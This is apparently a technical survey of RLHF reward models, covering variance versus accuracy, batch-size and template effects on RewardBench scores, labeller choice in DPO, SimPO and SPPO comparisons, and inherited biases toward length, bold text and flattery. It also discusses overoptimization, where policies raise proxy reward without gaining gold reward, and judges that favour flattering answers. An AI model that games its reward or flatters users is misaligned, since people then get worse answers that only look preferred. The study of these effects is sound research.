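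They tested the theory on Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on data with different shares of answers from the policy itself, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on the same overall scale, the squeezed model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. It was perfectly accurate because it kept ArmoRM's order, yet it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Some proxies even beat direct training on ArmoRM's scores for the first two passes through the prompts.

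Across these reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward after one pass was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy alone was negative, partly because the researchers had included a perfectly accurate model designed to make training slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance also brings a risk in longer runs, where the gold reward under a proxy leveled off sooner and could start to fall.

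### Where the findings agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from which reward models the researchers compared. Wen and colleagues' reward models all had the same base as the policy, and the reversed labels made some of them much worse than others. Malik and colleagues' data show a similar pattern under similar conditions. Across their 12 reward models built on Tülu 3 and trained with Tülu data, the correlation between leaderboard score and PPO result is 0.88. Without the three bad models it is −0.26, but nine models are too few for that to be evidence of a relationship. Ivison and colleagues and Frick and colleagues compared only usable reward models, so their results come from the range where leaderboard scores predict least.

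The lineage effect also fits another of Razin and colleagues' theorems, that different starting policies can have different best reward models. A reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. The group confirmed this with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9. The one that raised the gold reward most depended on which Pythia or Llama policy they trained. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, but because it was inaccurate, training with it raised its own reward without raising the gold reward. Low variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models failed with Tülu 3, but Malik and colleagues do not report the variances needed to test this.

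The same effect does not appear in the DPO experiment. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked third among the nine, although it comes from a different family than the Llama policy it labeled for. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so a reward model that gives them nearly equal scores can still produce good labels. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO needs new rewards as the policy changes.

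Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on another dataset could be misleading, and that accuracy on the policy's own answers was more relevant. But Wen and colleagues did not consistently make better predictions when they tested reward models on the policy's answers. The likely reason is that their reward models differed only in randomly reversed labels, which would cause similar errors on any text. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different kinds of answers, so each was weaker on the kind it had seen less of.

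Developers can check for both problems before a full training run. They can sample several answers per prompt from their own policy, measure how widely each candidate reward model's scores vary, and have people or a program judge a subset of the answers to estimate each model's accuracy. This takes far fewer resources than PPO, but nobody has yet shown that it identifies the right reward model across many policies.

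### The remaining role of scalar reward models

Developers now have several ways to train without a scalar reward model. For Tülu 3, whose data and methods are public, GPT-4o judged the answers in 270,000 preference pairs, and DPO can learn from such pairs directly. Razin and colleagues cite Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, as part of a growing use of reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, so the reward needs no model of human preference. For open-ended tasks, some of the 2026 experiments on overoptimization used rubrics or written verdicts from a language model as the reward.

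In comparisons on the same preference data, PPO with a scalar reward model did slightly better than DPO. Ivison and colleagues' PPO policies scored an average of 0.7 points higher than their DPO policies across five datasets. The best PPO policy in Malik and colleagues' experiments scored 60.7, while the DPO version of Tülu 3 scored 60.3. That margin is small given that the PPO score was the best of many runs, and PPO also requires more computation and tuning.

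Scalar reward models still have uses outside PPO. Malik and colleagues list filtering training data, choosing the best of several sampled answers for further fine-tuning, and best-of-n sampling when a chatbot is in use. These uses mostly require ranking existing answers, which is also what leaderboards measure best. A small scalar model can rank thousands of answers quickly, including ones that no program can check.

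## Did sharing a reward model make results comparable?

Sharing a reward model made results comparable within a single experiment, where one team runs every method, but it helped much less with comparisons between papers. The same weights can produce different scores under different software settings, and researchers using the same reward model still sample answers, tune training and evaluate the final policies differently. The resulting differences are often as large as the reported improvements.

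### One reward model, three accuracies

RewardBench's command-line tool measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in a preference dataset. A user ran it three times with the same reward model on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts processed together. Accuracy was 42.9% at a batch size of 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3. It should not have changed, because a reward model scores each text separately. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the RewardBench team looked for the cause.

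The reward model was Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter "cost model" from a group at Peking University. A cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers, so accuracy below 50% did not indicate a fault, but the accuracy should not have changed with batch size.

The team also ran five copies of one text through a DeBERTa reward model in a single batch and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would mean that 68% of people prefer one copy to another, even though the two are identical. A GPT-NeoX reward model returned −1.11 all five times.

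### Why the scores vary

The DeBERTa result came from Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most researchers use to run open models. According to Interconnects, the library doesn't properly support batching for DeBERTa but gives no warning. PairRM and the smallest OpenAssistant reward model both use DeBERTa, though the post doesn't report testing PairRM.

Another problem affects long texts. The library reads the reward at the token that marks the end of the text. When a text exceeds the length limit, the software cuts it short, and for one reward model based on Mistral it removed the end token without replacing it. The library then has no correct position from which to read the reward. In a preference pair, this may happen only to the longer answer, which would distort the comparison.

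The chat template, the set of markers that show where the prompt ends and the answer begins, also matters because a reward model learns to score text that contains the markers used in its training. The user had run Beaver without its template. When the team repeated the test with improved code and a batch size of 1, Beaver's accuracy was 46.6% without the template and 45.2% with it.

Some variation comes from rounding. To save memory, researchers usually run reward models with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.002 apart between 2 and 4. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding. The errors build up over many layers. Models that encode word order with rotary position embeddings, as Llama and most other recent models do, are especially prone to this. The team found that using 32-bit numbers reduced the problem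 but did not remove it.

Many developers also set up their reward models incorrectly. The library's usual tool for building them is a general classifier, which outputs one score per category. An ordinary reward model needs only one category, but many public ones have more, so it is unclear which score is the reward. Some developers include several categories on purpose, to score separate qualities of an answer, and supply code that handles the output. Interconnects advises checking a downloaded reward model before trusting it.

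Even the number of test items can change, because a common tool for spreading work over several processors can add or drop items.

### How much error remains

The team stopped the software from cutting long texts and moved the padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, from the end of each text to the start. These are some of its results on 985 UltraFeedback pairs:

| Reward model and settings | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 | Average gap between chosen and rejected |
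|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, correctly implemented model | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 2.64 |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.82 |
| Beaver, correct template | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.16 |
| Beaver, no template | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% | −0.09 |
| Beaver, no template, before the changes | 43.1% | 47.7% | not reported | −0.09 |

The changes reduced the variation in Beaver's accuracy from 4.6 points, measured without its template, to 1.4 points, counting two more batch sizes that the table omits. Interconnects concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable for most accuracy results.

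The post also suggests that reward models with a wide average gap between chosen and rejected answers are less sensitive to this noise. The table doesn't support this, because the strong model's accuracy varied by 1.1 points, slightly more than OpenAssistant's or that of Beaver with the correct template. The average gap is a poor guide because noise can change which answer scores higher only when the two scores are nearly equal. A reward model with a gap of +3 on half the pairs and −3 on the rest has an average gap of zero, but small errors would hardly affect its accuracy.

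An error of one point is larger than many differences that researchers treat as meaningful, such as the 0.1-point lead of the best of Skywork's eight loss functions. Running every model with the same code and batch size makes a ranking repeatable, but no more likely to put two models with close scores in the right order.

The same noise does less harm when a reward model labels preference pairs. The best and worst of several answers usually differ in score by much more than a rounding error, so the labels stay the same. The DeBERTa fault is more serious because two of the model's five scores for the same text were 0.77 apart, enough to change which answer a researcher marks as chosen.

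Even with correct software, reward models are sensitive to how people write the prompt and the answers. *reWordBench* alters these inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking of the answers. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy even after minor changes, and some did significantly worse than random guessing. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut this drop in accuracy roughly in half on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. Until such training is common, two groups that use the same reward model may get scores that are not comparable if they format their prompts slightly differently.

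### Public reward models as labellers

Researchers developed several widely used training methods from 2024 by training a policy on the answers that a public reward model ranked best and worst.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, which trains the policy in rounds on its own answers. PairRM estimates the probability $P(y)$ that an answer $y$ beats the policy's other answers to the same prompt, and training aims for

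$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\left(P(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Answers that win more than half the time become more probable, and the others less so.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, simplified DPO so that it no longer needs a copy of the starting policy. Their loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

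$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The loss compares the answers' average log probability per token, and $\gamma$ is the margin the chosen answer should have over the rejected one.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe for iterative DPO, which samples and labels new answers in each round, without proposing a new loss. They also trained and released a reward model. It and FsfairX both average 84.7 on the four main RewardBench sections, and the two appear to be the same model.

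| Work | Labeller | Policy | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Final evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | PairRM | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2; Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 60,000 from UltraFeedback, a third in each of three rounds | 5 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Meng and colleagues, first version | PairRM | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2; Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, one round | 5 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, academic tests |
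| Meng and colleagues, July 2024 | ArmoRM, version 0.1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, one round | 5 | The same |
| Meng and colleagues, September 2024 | ArmoRM, version 0.1 | Gemma-2-9B-it | UltraFeedback, one round | Up to 5 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, academic tests |
| Dong and colleagues | Their own 8-billion-parameter model | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned by the group | 60,000 from six collections, a third in each of three rounds | 8 or 16 (the report gives both numbers) | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, academic tests |

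All three groups used AlpacaEval 2 as a main test, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. Percentages in the rest of this section are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates unless otherwise noted.

### The same labeller in different hands

SPPO and SimPO look easy to compare because both groups trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on UltraFeedback prompts, sampled five answers to each prompt and used PairRM to pick the best and worst. Each group also trained a DPO model using PairRM's labels. Another DPO model comes from Snorkel AI. Wu and colleagues copied Snorkel AI's setup for SPPO, including the split of the prompts into three parts.

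| Policy | Trained by | Rounds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | – | – | 17.1% |
| DPO | Wu and colleagues | 3 | 22.3% (24.2% after round 2) |
| DPO | Snorkel AI | 3 | 26.4% |
| DPO | Meng and colleagues | 1 | 26.8% |
| SPPO | Wu and colleagues | 3 | 28.5% |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 1 | 32.1% |

SimPO's 3.6-point lead over SPPO is weak evidence that it is the better algorithm. Meng and colleagues' DPO policy also leads Wu and colleagues' by 2.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the round, even though both were trained with the same algorithm, labeller, starting policy and source of prompts. Differences in sampling or tuning could therefore account for most or all of SimPO's lead.

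A better comparison measures each algorithm against the DPO run from its own laboratory. SPPO gains 4.3 points over the best DPO round, and SimPO gains 5.3. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the uncorrected win rate of most Mistral policies.

The Snorkel model also makes SPPO's advantage over DPO harder to judge. Wu and colleagues tuned both algorithms with the same procedure, so the 4.3-point gain is a reasonable estimate within their own experiments. But SPPO leads Snorkel's DPO model, which was built with the same materials, by only 2.1 points, so the DPO run in the SPPO paper may not have been as good as it could be.

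Wu and colleagues' choice of settings may have contributed. They picked the settings with the highest win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. PairRM therefore both labelled the training data and evaluated the policies during development, although it did not judge the final tests. The scores of their policies trained with IPO, another variant of DPO, fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third, and they note that DPO and IPO policies tended to get worse on other benchmarks when optimized for PairRM.

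Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are also hard to compare because the papers report different scores for the unchanged model. SimPO's 44.7% is 5.9 points above SPPO's 38.8%, but about half of that gap existed before training, since the unchanged model scores 26.0% in the SimPO paper and 22.9% in the SPPO paper. Dong and colleagues also list 22.9%. The SimPO group sampled its Llama answers at a temperature of 0.9, which adds moderate randomness, and a different setting might explain the lower figure.

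### Even the labels can differ

PairRM compares answers in pairs, so an answer's score is its average lead over all the answers sampled for that prompt. These leads need not be consistent with one another. Suppose PairRM gives A a lead of 1 over B and of 0.5 over C, and gives B a lead of 3 over C. Counting zero for each answer's comparison with itself, the average scores are

$$A: \frac{0 + 1 + 0.5}{3} = 0.50 \qquad B: \frac{-1 + 0 + 3}{3} = 0.67 \qquad C: \frac{-0.5 - 3 + 0}{3} = -1.17$$

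B ranks first even though A beats it in a direct comparison. If the policy had not produced C, A would have ranked first. Two laboratories using identical PairRM weights can therefore label the same two answers differently because the other answers they sampled were different. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because it scores each answer separately.

SPPO also uses more of PairRM's output than DPO does, because it uses win probabilities while DPO uses only the label for which answer is better. If one labeller gives the best answer a win probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, DPO receives the same label from both, but SPPO's target for that answer is four times as large with the first labeller. An overconfident labeller would therefore affect SPPO more than DPO.

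*S-SPPO* (2026) addresses this weakness by adjusting the preference margin according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. It still names PairRM as an example of a suitable labeller, three years after that model came out. Using the same labeller makes a new method easier to compare with SPPO, but only if researchers also rerun SPPO under their own conditions.

### SimPO with two labellers

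In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments on SimPO and eight competing algorithms, using ArmoRM instead of PairRM to label the data. Readers can therefore compare the effect of changing the labeller with the effect of changing the algorithm.

| Algorithm | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 9.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 48.0% | 6.9 |
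| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 1.0 |
| RRHF | 31.3% | 37.9% | 6.6 |
| CPO | 28.9% | 34.1% | 5.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | 9.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 7.0 |

SimPO leads DPO by 4.4 points when both use PairRM's labels and by 5.5 when both use ArmoRM's. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raises DPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 9.0. The older algorithms DPO, R-DPO and IPO score higher with ArmoRM's labels than SimPO does with PairRM's. If one paper had reported DPO with ArmoRM and another SimPO with PairRM, readers might have concluded that DPO was the better algorithm.

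The best and worst algorithms are 18 points apart with PairRM's labels and 20 points apart with ArmoRM's, so the choice of algorithm still matters. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM improves results by 1.0 to 11.2 points, depending on the algorithm, so adding a constant to PairRM results won't convert them into ArmoRM results. SimPO stays first and SLiC-HF stays last, but ORPO rises from eighth place to fifth and KTO falls from fifth into a tie for seventh.

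The two main algorithms show a similar pattern on other measures, but the differences are smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions where a GPT-4 model again judges the answers.

| Measure | Unchanged Llama | DPO, PairRM | DPO, ArmoRM | SimPO, PairRM | SimPO, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 25.3 | 37.9 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 |
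| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 68.7 | 49.8 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 55.7 |

With ArmoRM's labels, DPO and SimPO tie on win rate before it is corrected for length, and SimPO leads only after the correction. Both algorithms made the model worse at mathematics with either labeller, but the decline was smaller with ArmoRM's labels.

The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the labeller's effect, because the researchers also changed SimPO's $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and its $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3 when they switched to ArmoRM. This lowered the target lead in average log probability, $\gamma/\beta$, from 0.56 to 0.30. The appendix with the ArmoRM results includes no run of SimPO with PairRM's labels and the new settings, so some of the nine-point gain may come from tuning. The other algorithms' gains are better evidence that the labeller mattered, since six of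 the eight improved by more than six points.

Tuning can have an effect this large. In a later test with the Llama model, Meng and colleagues halved SimPO's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The win rate fell from 53.7% to 44.6%, about the same loss as going back to PairRM. The lower rate also preserved the model's mathematical ability. On a version of GSM8K without worked examples, the model scored 78.5 before SimPO training and 77.0 after training at the lower rate, while the released version scored 57.4.

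The starting policy can also change the side effects. Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM and UltraFeedback prompts to train Google's chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it, as well. At the learning rate that lowered Llama's mathematics score by 21 points, Gemma's stayed at its original 87.4, so judging ArmoRM's labels by Llama alone would have led to a wrong warning for Gemma.

### Other experiments that swapped the labeller

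Dong and colleagues repeated their training with UltraRM-13B as the labeller. The resulting policy won 20.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, while the one trained with their own reward model won 31.3%. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset had reached 22.5%, so sampling new answers in each round gave no benefit with the weaker labeller. On Arena-Hard the difference was smaller, 24.3% with UltraRM-13B against 29.1% with their own model.

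Training loss did not reveal the problem, because a policy can fit a labeller's choices well even when those choices are poor. The loss was lower with UltraRM, which the researchers thought might mean that its preferences were more consistent and easier to learn.

By contrast, in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, swapping one usable Tülu-based reward model for another changed the result by at most 1.2 points. The effect was somewhere in between in the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, which LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* also presents. There, 44 Arena points separated the chatbots trained with the best and worst labellers.

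How much swapping reward models changes the results probably depends on how different the models are. Dong and colleagues replaced a labeller that averaged 84.7 on RewardBench with one that averaged 67.3. In the swap between PairRM and ArmoRM, ArmoRM is 20 times the size of PairRM. Both swaps fit the earlier finding that leaderboard scores mainly help to rule out weak reward models. The outcome measures also differ, since AlpacaEval 2 tests only chat, while Malik and colleagues averaged nine tasks.

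Results also depend on the final evaluator. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same policy with a different AlpacaEval 2 configuration, its win rate rose from 31.3% to 37.2%. That 5.9-point difference is as large as the gap between SimPO and SPPO on Llama. Dong and colleagues said that the second configuration agreed better with human judgement, but they kept the first for their main results.

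Research groups also differ in how they choose which policy to publish. Dong and colleagues could reach 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but only with significantly lower scores on academic tests, so they presented a more balanced policy after people had examined its answers. The Llama policy that Meng and colleagues released in July 2024 had the higher chat score but also the large loss in mathematics. A table of only their AlpacaEval 2 results would not show this difference in priorities.

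### What a fair comparison needs

Sharing a reward model makes a comparison fair only when the rest of the experiment also matches. Which parts have to match depends on what the researchers want to compare.

| Comparison | What must be the same |
|---|---|
| Average rewards of two finished policies | Reward-model checkpoint, scoring code, chat template, prompts and sampling settings |
| Two training algorithms | Starting policy, labelled answers, amount of tuning, and final evaluator with its configuration |
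| Two labellers | Starting policy, sampled answers, algorithm, amount of tuning, and final evaluator with its configuration |

Papers need to name the exact reward model checkpoint, because "ArmoRM" or "Skywork's reward model" can refer to several versions. The same is true of policies. The SimPO paper reports both 44.7% and 53.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, so anyone who cites a SimPO baseline needs to say which labeller was used.

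Even with a matching setup, overoptimization could explain a higher average reward if either policy was trained against the reward model used to score it. PairRM can't provide average rewards on a common scale because its scores depend on the other answers to the prompt, so researchers who use it have to compare the policies' answers directly and report a win rate.

It is fairer to search the same number of settings for each method, and choose the best with a measure that played no part in the labelling, than to give every method identical settings. Using the same $\beta$ throughout, for example, can favor whichever method the researchers tuned first. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every algorithm in their first set of experiments and found that many supposed improvements on DPO then had no advantage over it.

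Comparisons between papers need at least one shared baseline. Before comparing a new algorithm with SimPO's published score, researchers can train DPO with the same labeller and starting policy. If their DPO result is close to the one in the SimPO paper, the setups are probably similar enough for a rough comparison. If the two results differ by several points, as they did between the SPPO and SimPO papers, researchers should rerun SimPO instead of copying its score.

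Publishing the labelled preference pairs would remove much of this work. Other groups could then train on the same data without sampling answers or running the reward model, so batch size, templates and rounding would no longer affect the labels. This works for algorithms that train on a fixed dataset, such as SimPO and ordinary DPO. PPO and iterative methods need new scores as the policy changes, so researchers using them would still have to publish the scoring code and its settings along with the name of the reward model.

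## Did models trained on public reward models pick up their taste for length and format?

Policies do pick up a reward model's preference for length or formatting. When researchers optimized the same language model against different reward models, its responses became longer or more heavily formatted if the reward model favored those features. Most of these experiments used reward models the researchers had trained themselves, so the evidence about popular public reward models is less direct. It consists mainly of probes that show which features a reward model favors, along with one released policy whose responses show the features favored by the reward model that labelled its training data.

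### How a small preference grows

Good answers are often somewhat longer than bad ones, so a reward model can lower its training loss by giving a little credit for length. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.1 for every 100 words:

| Answer | Words | Quality | Length bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| B | 300 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| C | 150 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
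| D | 200 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

This reward model orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. But best-of-4 sampling returns B, which is three times as long as A and slightly worse. The bonus matters most when the leading candidates are close in quality, which becomes more common as n grows.

Training can amplify the preference much further. PPO's objective favors each answer by a factor of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so if a feature adds $b$ to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the odds of that feature by

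$$e^{b/\beta}$$

If a reward model gives a bonus of 0.1 for bold text, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people prefer the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 52.5% of the time, a difference few audits would detect. Training with $\beta = 0.05$ would multiply the odds of using bold text by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a policy that used it in 20% of its answers would end up using it in 65%.

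### How much of the reward is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for length. The researchers trained reward models on three public preference datasets, then used PPO to optimize 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies against those models. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, technical answers ranked by website votes; and RLCD, dialogues with machine-made preferences.

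The researchers separated the effect of length from other changes by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each range. Suppose 100-token answers average a reward of 0 before training and 0.1 after, while 200-token answers go from 1.0 to 1.1. If a policy wrote only 100-token answers before training and only 200-token answers after, its average reward would rise by 1.1, but only 0.1 of that would be improvement at equal length.

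They also ran PPO without a reward model, using the reward $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer has the target length $L$. As a simpler check, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters compared the results with the starting policy's answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
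| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is imprecise because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap, 15% of the gain was not due to length. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

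The simulated raters' possible preference for long answers can't fully explain the length-only results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocks repetitive padding and so pushes the policy toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only policies wrote answers at least as long in two of the three settings but lost most of their advantage there.

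The preference data did not strongly favor longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of WebGPT's labels, 60% of Stack's and 63% of RLCD's. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation, and its reward model was the least accurate, at 61.5%. This suggests that length is one of the few patterns a reward model can learn when most preferences are hard to predict. The researchers tracked each training pair over several passes and found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs. Confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, even when the label favored the shorter one.

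### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested public reward models directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected chatbot answers containing a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and recorded how often each model scored the original higher. A model with no bias toward or against the feature would do so about half the time. With 200 pairs per feature, chance alone could shift that rate by about seven percentage points.

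| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |

An affirmative opening is a word such as "Sure". All four public models favor bold text, but they differ on emojis and links, so researchers who switch reward models also change some of these preferences. The percentages show how often a model favors a feature, not how strongly.

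The next experiment traced a bias from the training data to the policy. The group removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

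Zhang and colleagues used four of these reward models, one unaltered and three biased, for best-of-n sampling and DPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct. All four made bold text and lists more common, and the biased ones generally had a stronger effect. In best-of-n sampling with the reward model biased toward both bold text and lists, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

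A third set of runs started from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that Dong and colleagues had used for *RLHF Workflow*. This starting policy almost never used bold text. The table compares these runs with Dong and colleagues' own released policy. The last column is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Policy | Reward model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
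| Starting policy | – | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | Deliberately biased | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | Deliberately biased | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | Deliberately biased | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO | Their public model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

The bias grew much more when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. Three rounds of DPO used the same number of prompts as the single round but produced six times as much bold text.

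The last row is the best available sign that policies pick up format preferences from a reward model people actually download. Dong and colleagues apparently labelled their data with FsfairX, which favored bold text in 96% of the probes. Their policy went from almost no bold text to using it in 41.5% of answers, more than the deliberately biased reward model produced. The two groups used the same starting policy and code but different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

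### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

A preference for formatting is a defect only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models with human judges instead of assuming that a reward model should prefer the formatted response 50% of the time. They trained no policy, but tested four reward models trained on Skywork's cleaned dataset. Two of these match Skywork's own releases in size and base model.

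For each of five features, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, so the reward models could not score one higher simply because GPT-4o had rewritten it. Three people judged each pair.

The reward models scored the version with lists or similar structure higher 89.5% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. Disagreement was over 50% for vague answers and technical jargon, and averaged 39.4% across all five features. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, a milder bias than Singhal and colleagues' correlations might suggest, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

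The reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but not on the same questions, so they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. When used as judges, the chat models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing a public reward model with one of these judges could therefore make a policy more sycophantic.

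The researchers examined 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs to look for the source of the biases. An answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time when only it was structured, and 54.4% of the time when only it used jargon. They describe the labels as human choices, which is only partly true, because the reward model ArmoRM labelled the Magpie Ultra pairs.

### Harmless rewording

*reWordBench* measures how much harmless rewording affects reward models. It alters RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways, including paraphrasing, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the text and renaming variables in code. It tests ten of RewardBench's top models, seven that output a score and three that generate a verdict. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, reversed its preference after a change of a few words.

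RewardBench's mathematics pairs mark right and wrong answers differently, one with a box and the other with a heading. Swapping these formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

This sensitivity may not affect a policy the way a preference for length does. If rewording raises and lowers rewards at random, best-of-n sampling will sometimes pick a worse answer, but the policy's style won't drift in any particular direction. A policy can, however, learn a consistent preference, such as one for boxed answers.

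### Which experiments isolate the reward model

To show that a policy learned a reward model's preference for length or format, researchers need to train the same starting policy with the same prompts and algorithm, change only the reward model, and compare the length and format of the resulting answers. Longer answers after PPO aren't enough evidence, because the algorithm or the prompts could have caused the increase.

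| Work | Reward models | Policy optimized? | Only the reward model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Their own | PPO | Yes, in the runs with altered preference data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public ones probed; their own used for training | Best-of-n, DPO, PPO | Yes, in the best-of-n and one-round DPO runs |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four trained on Skywork's data | No | – |
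| *reWordBench* | Ten top models probed; new ones used for training | Best-of-64 and fine-tuning | Yes, but the outcome was overall quality |

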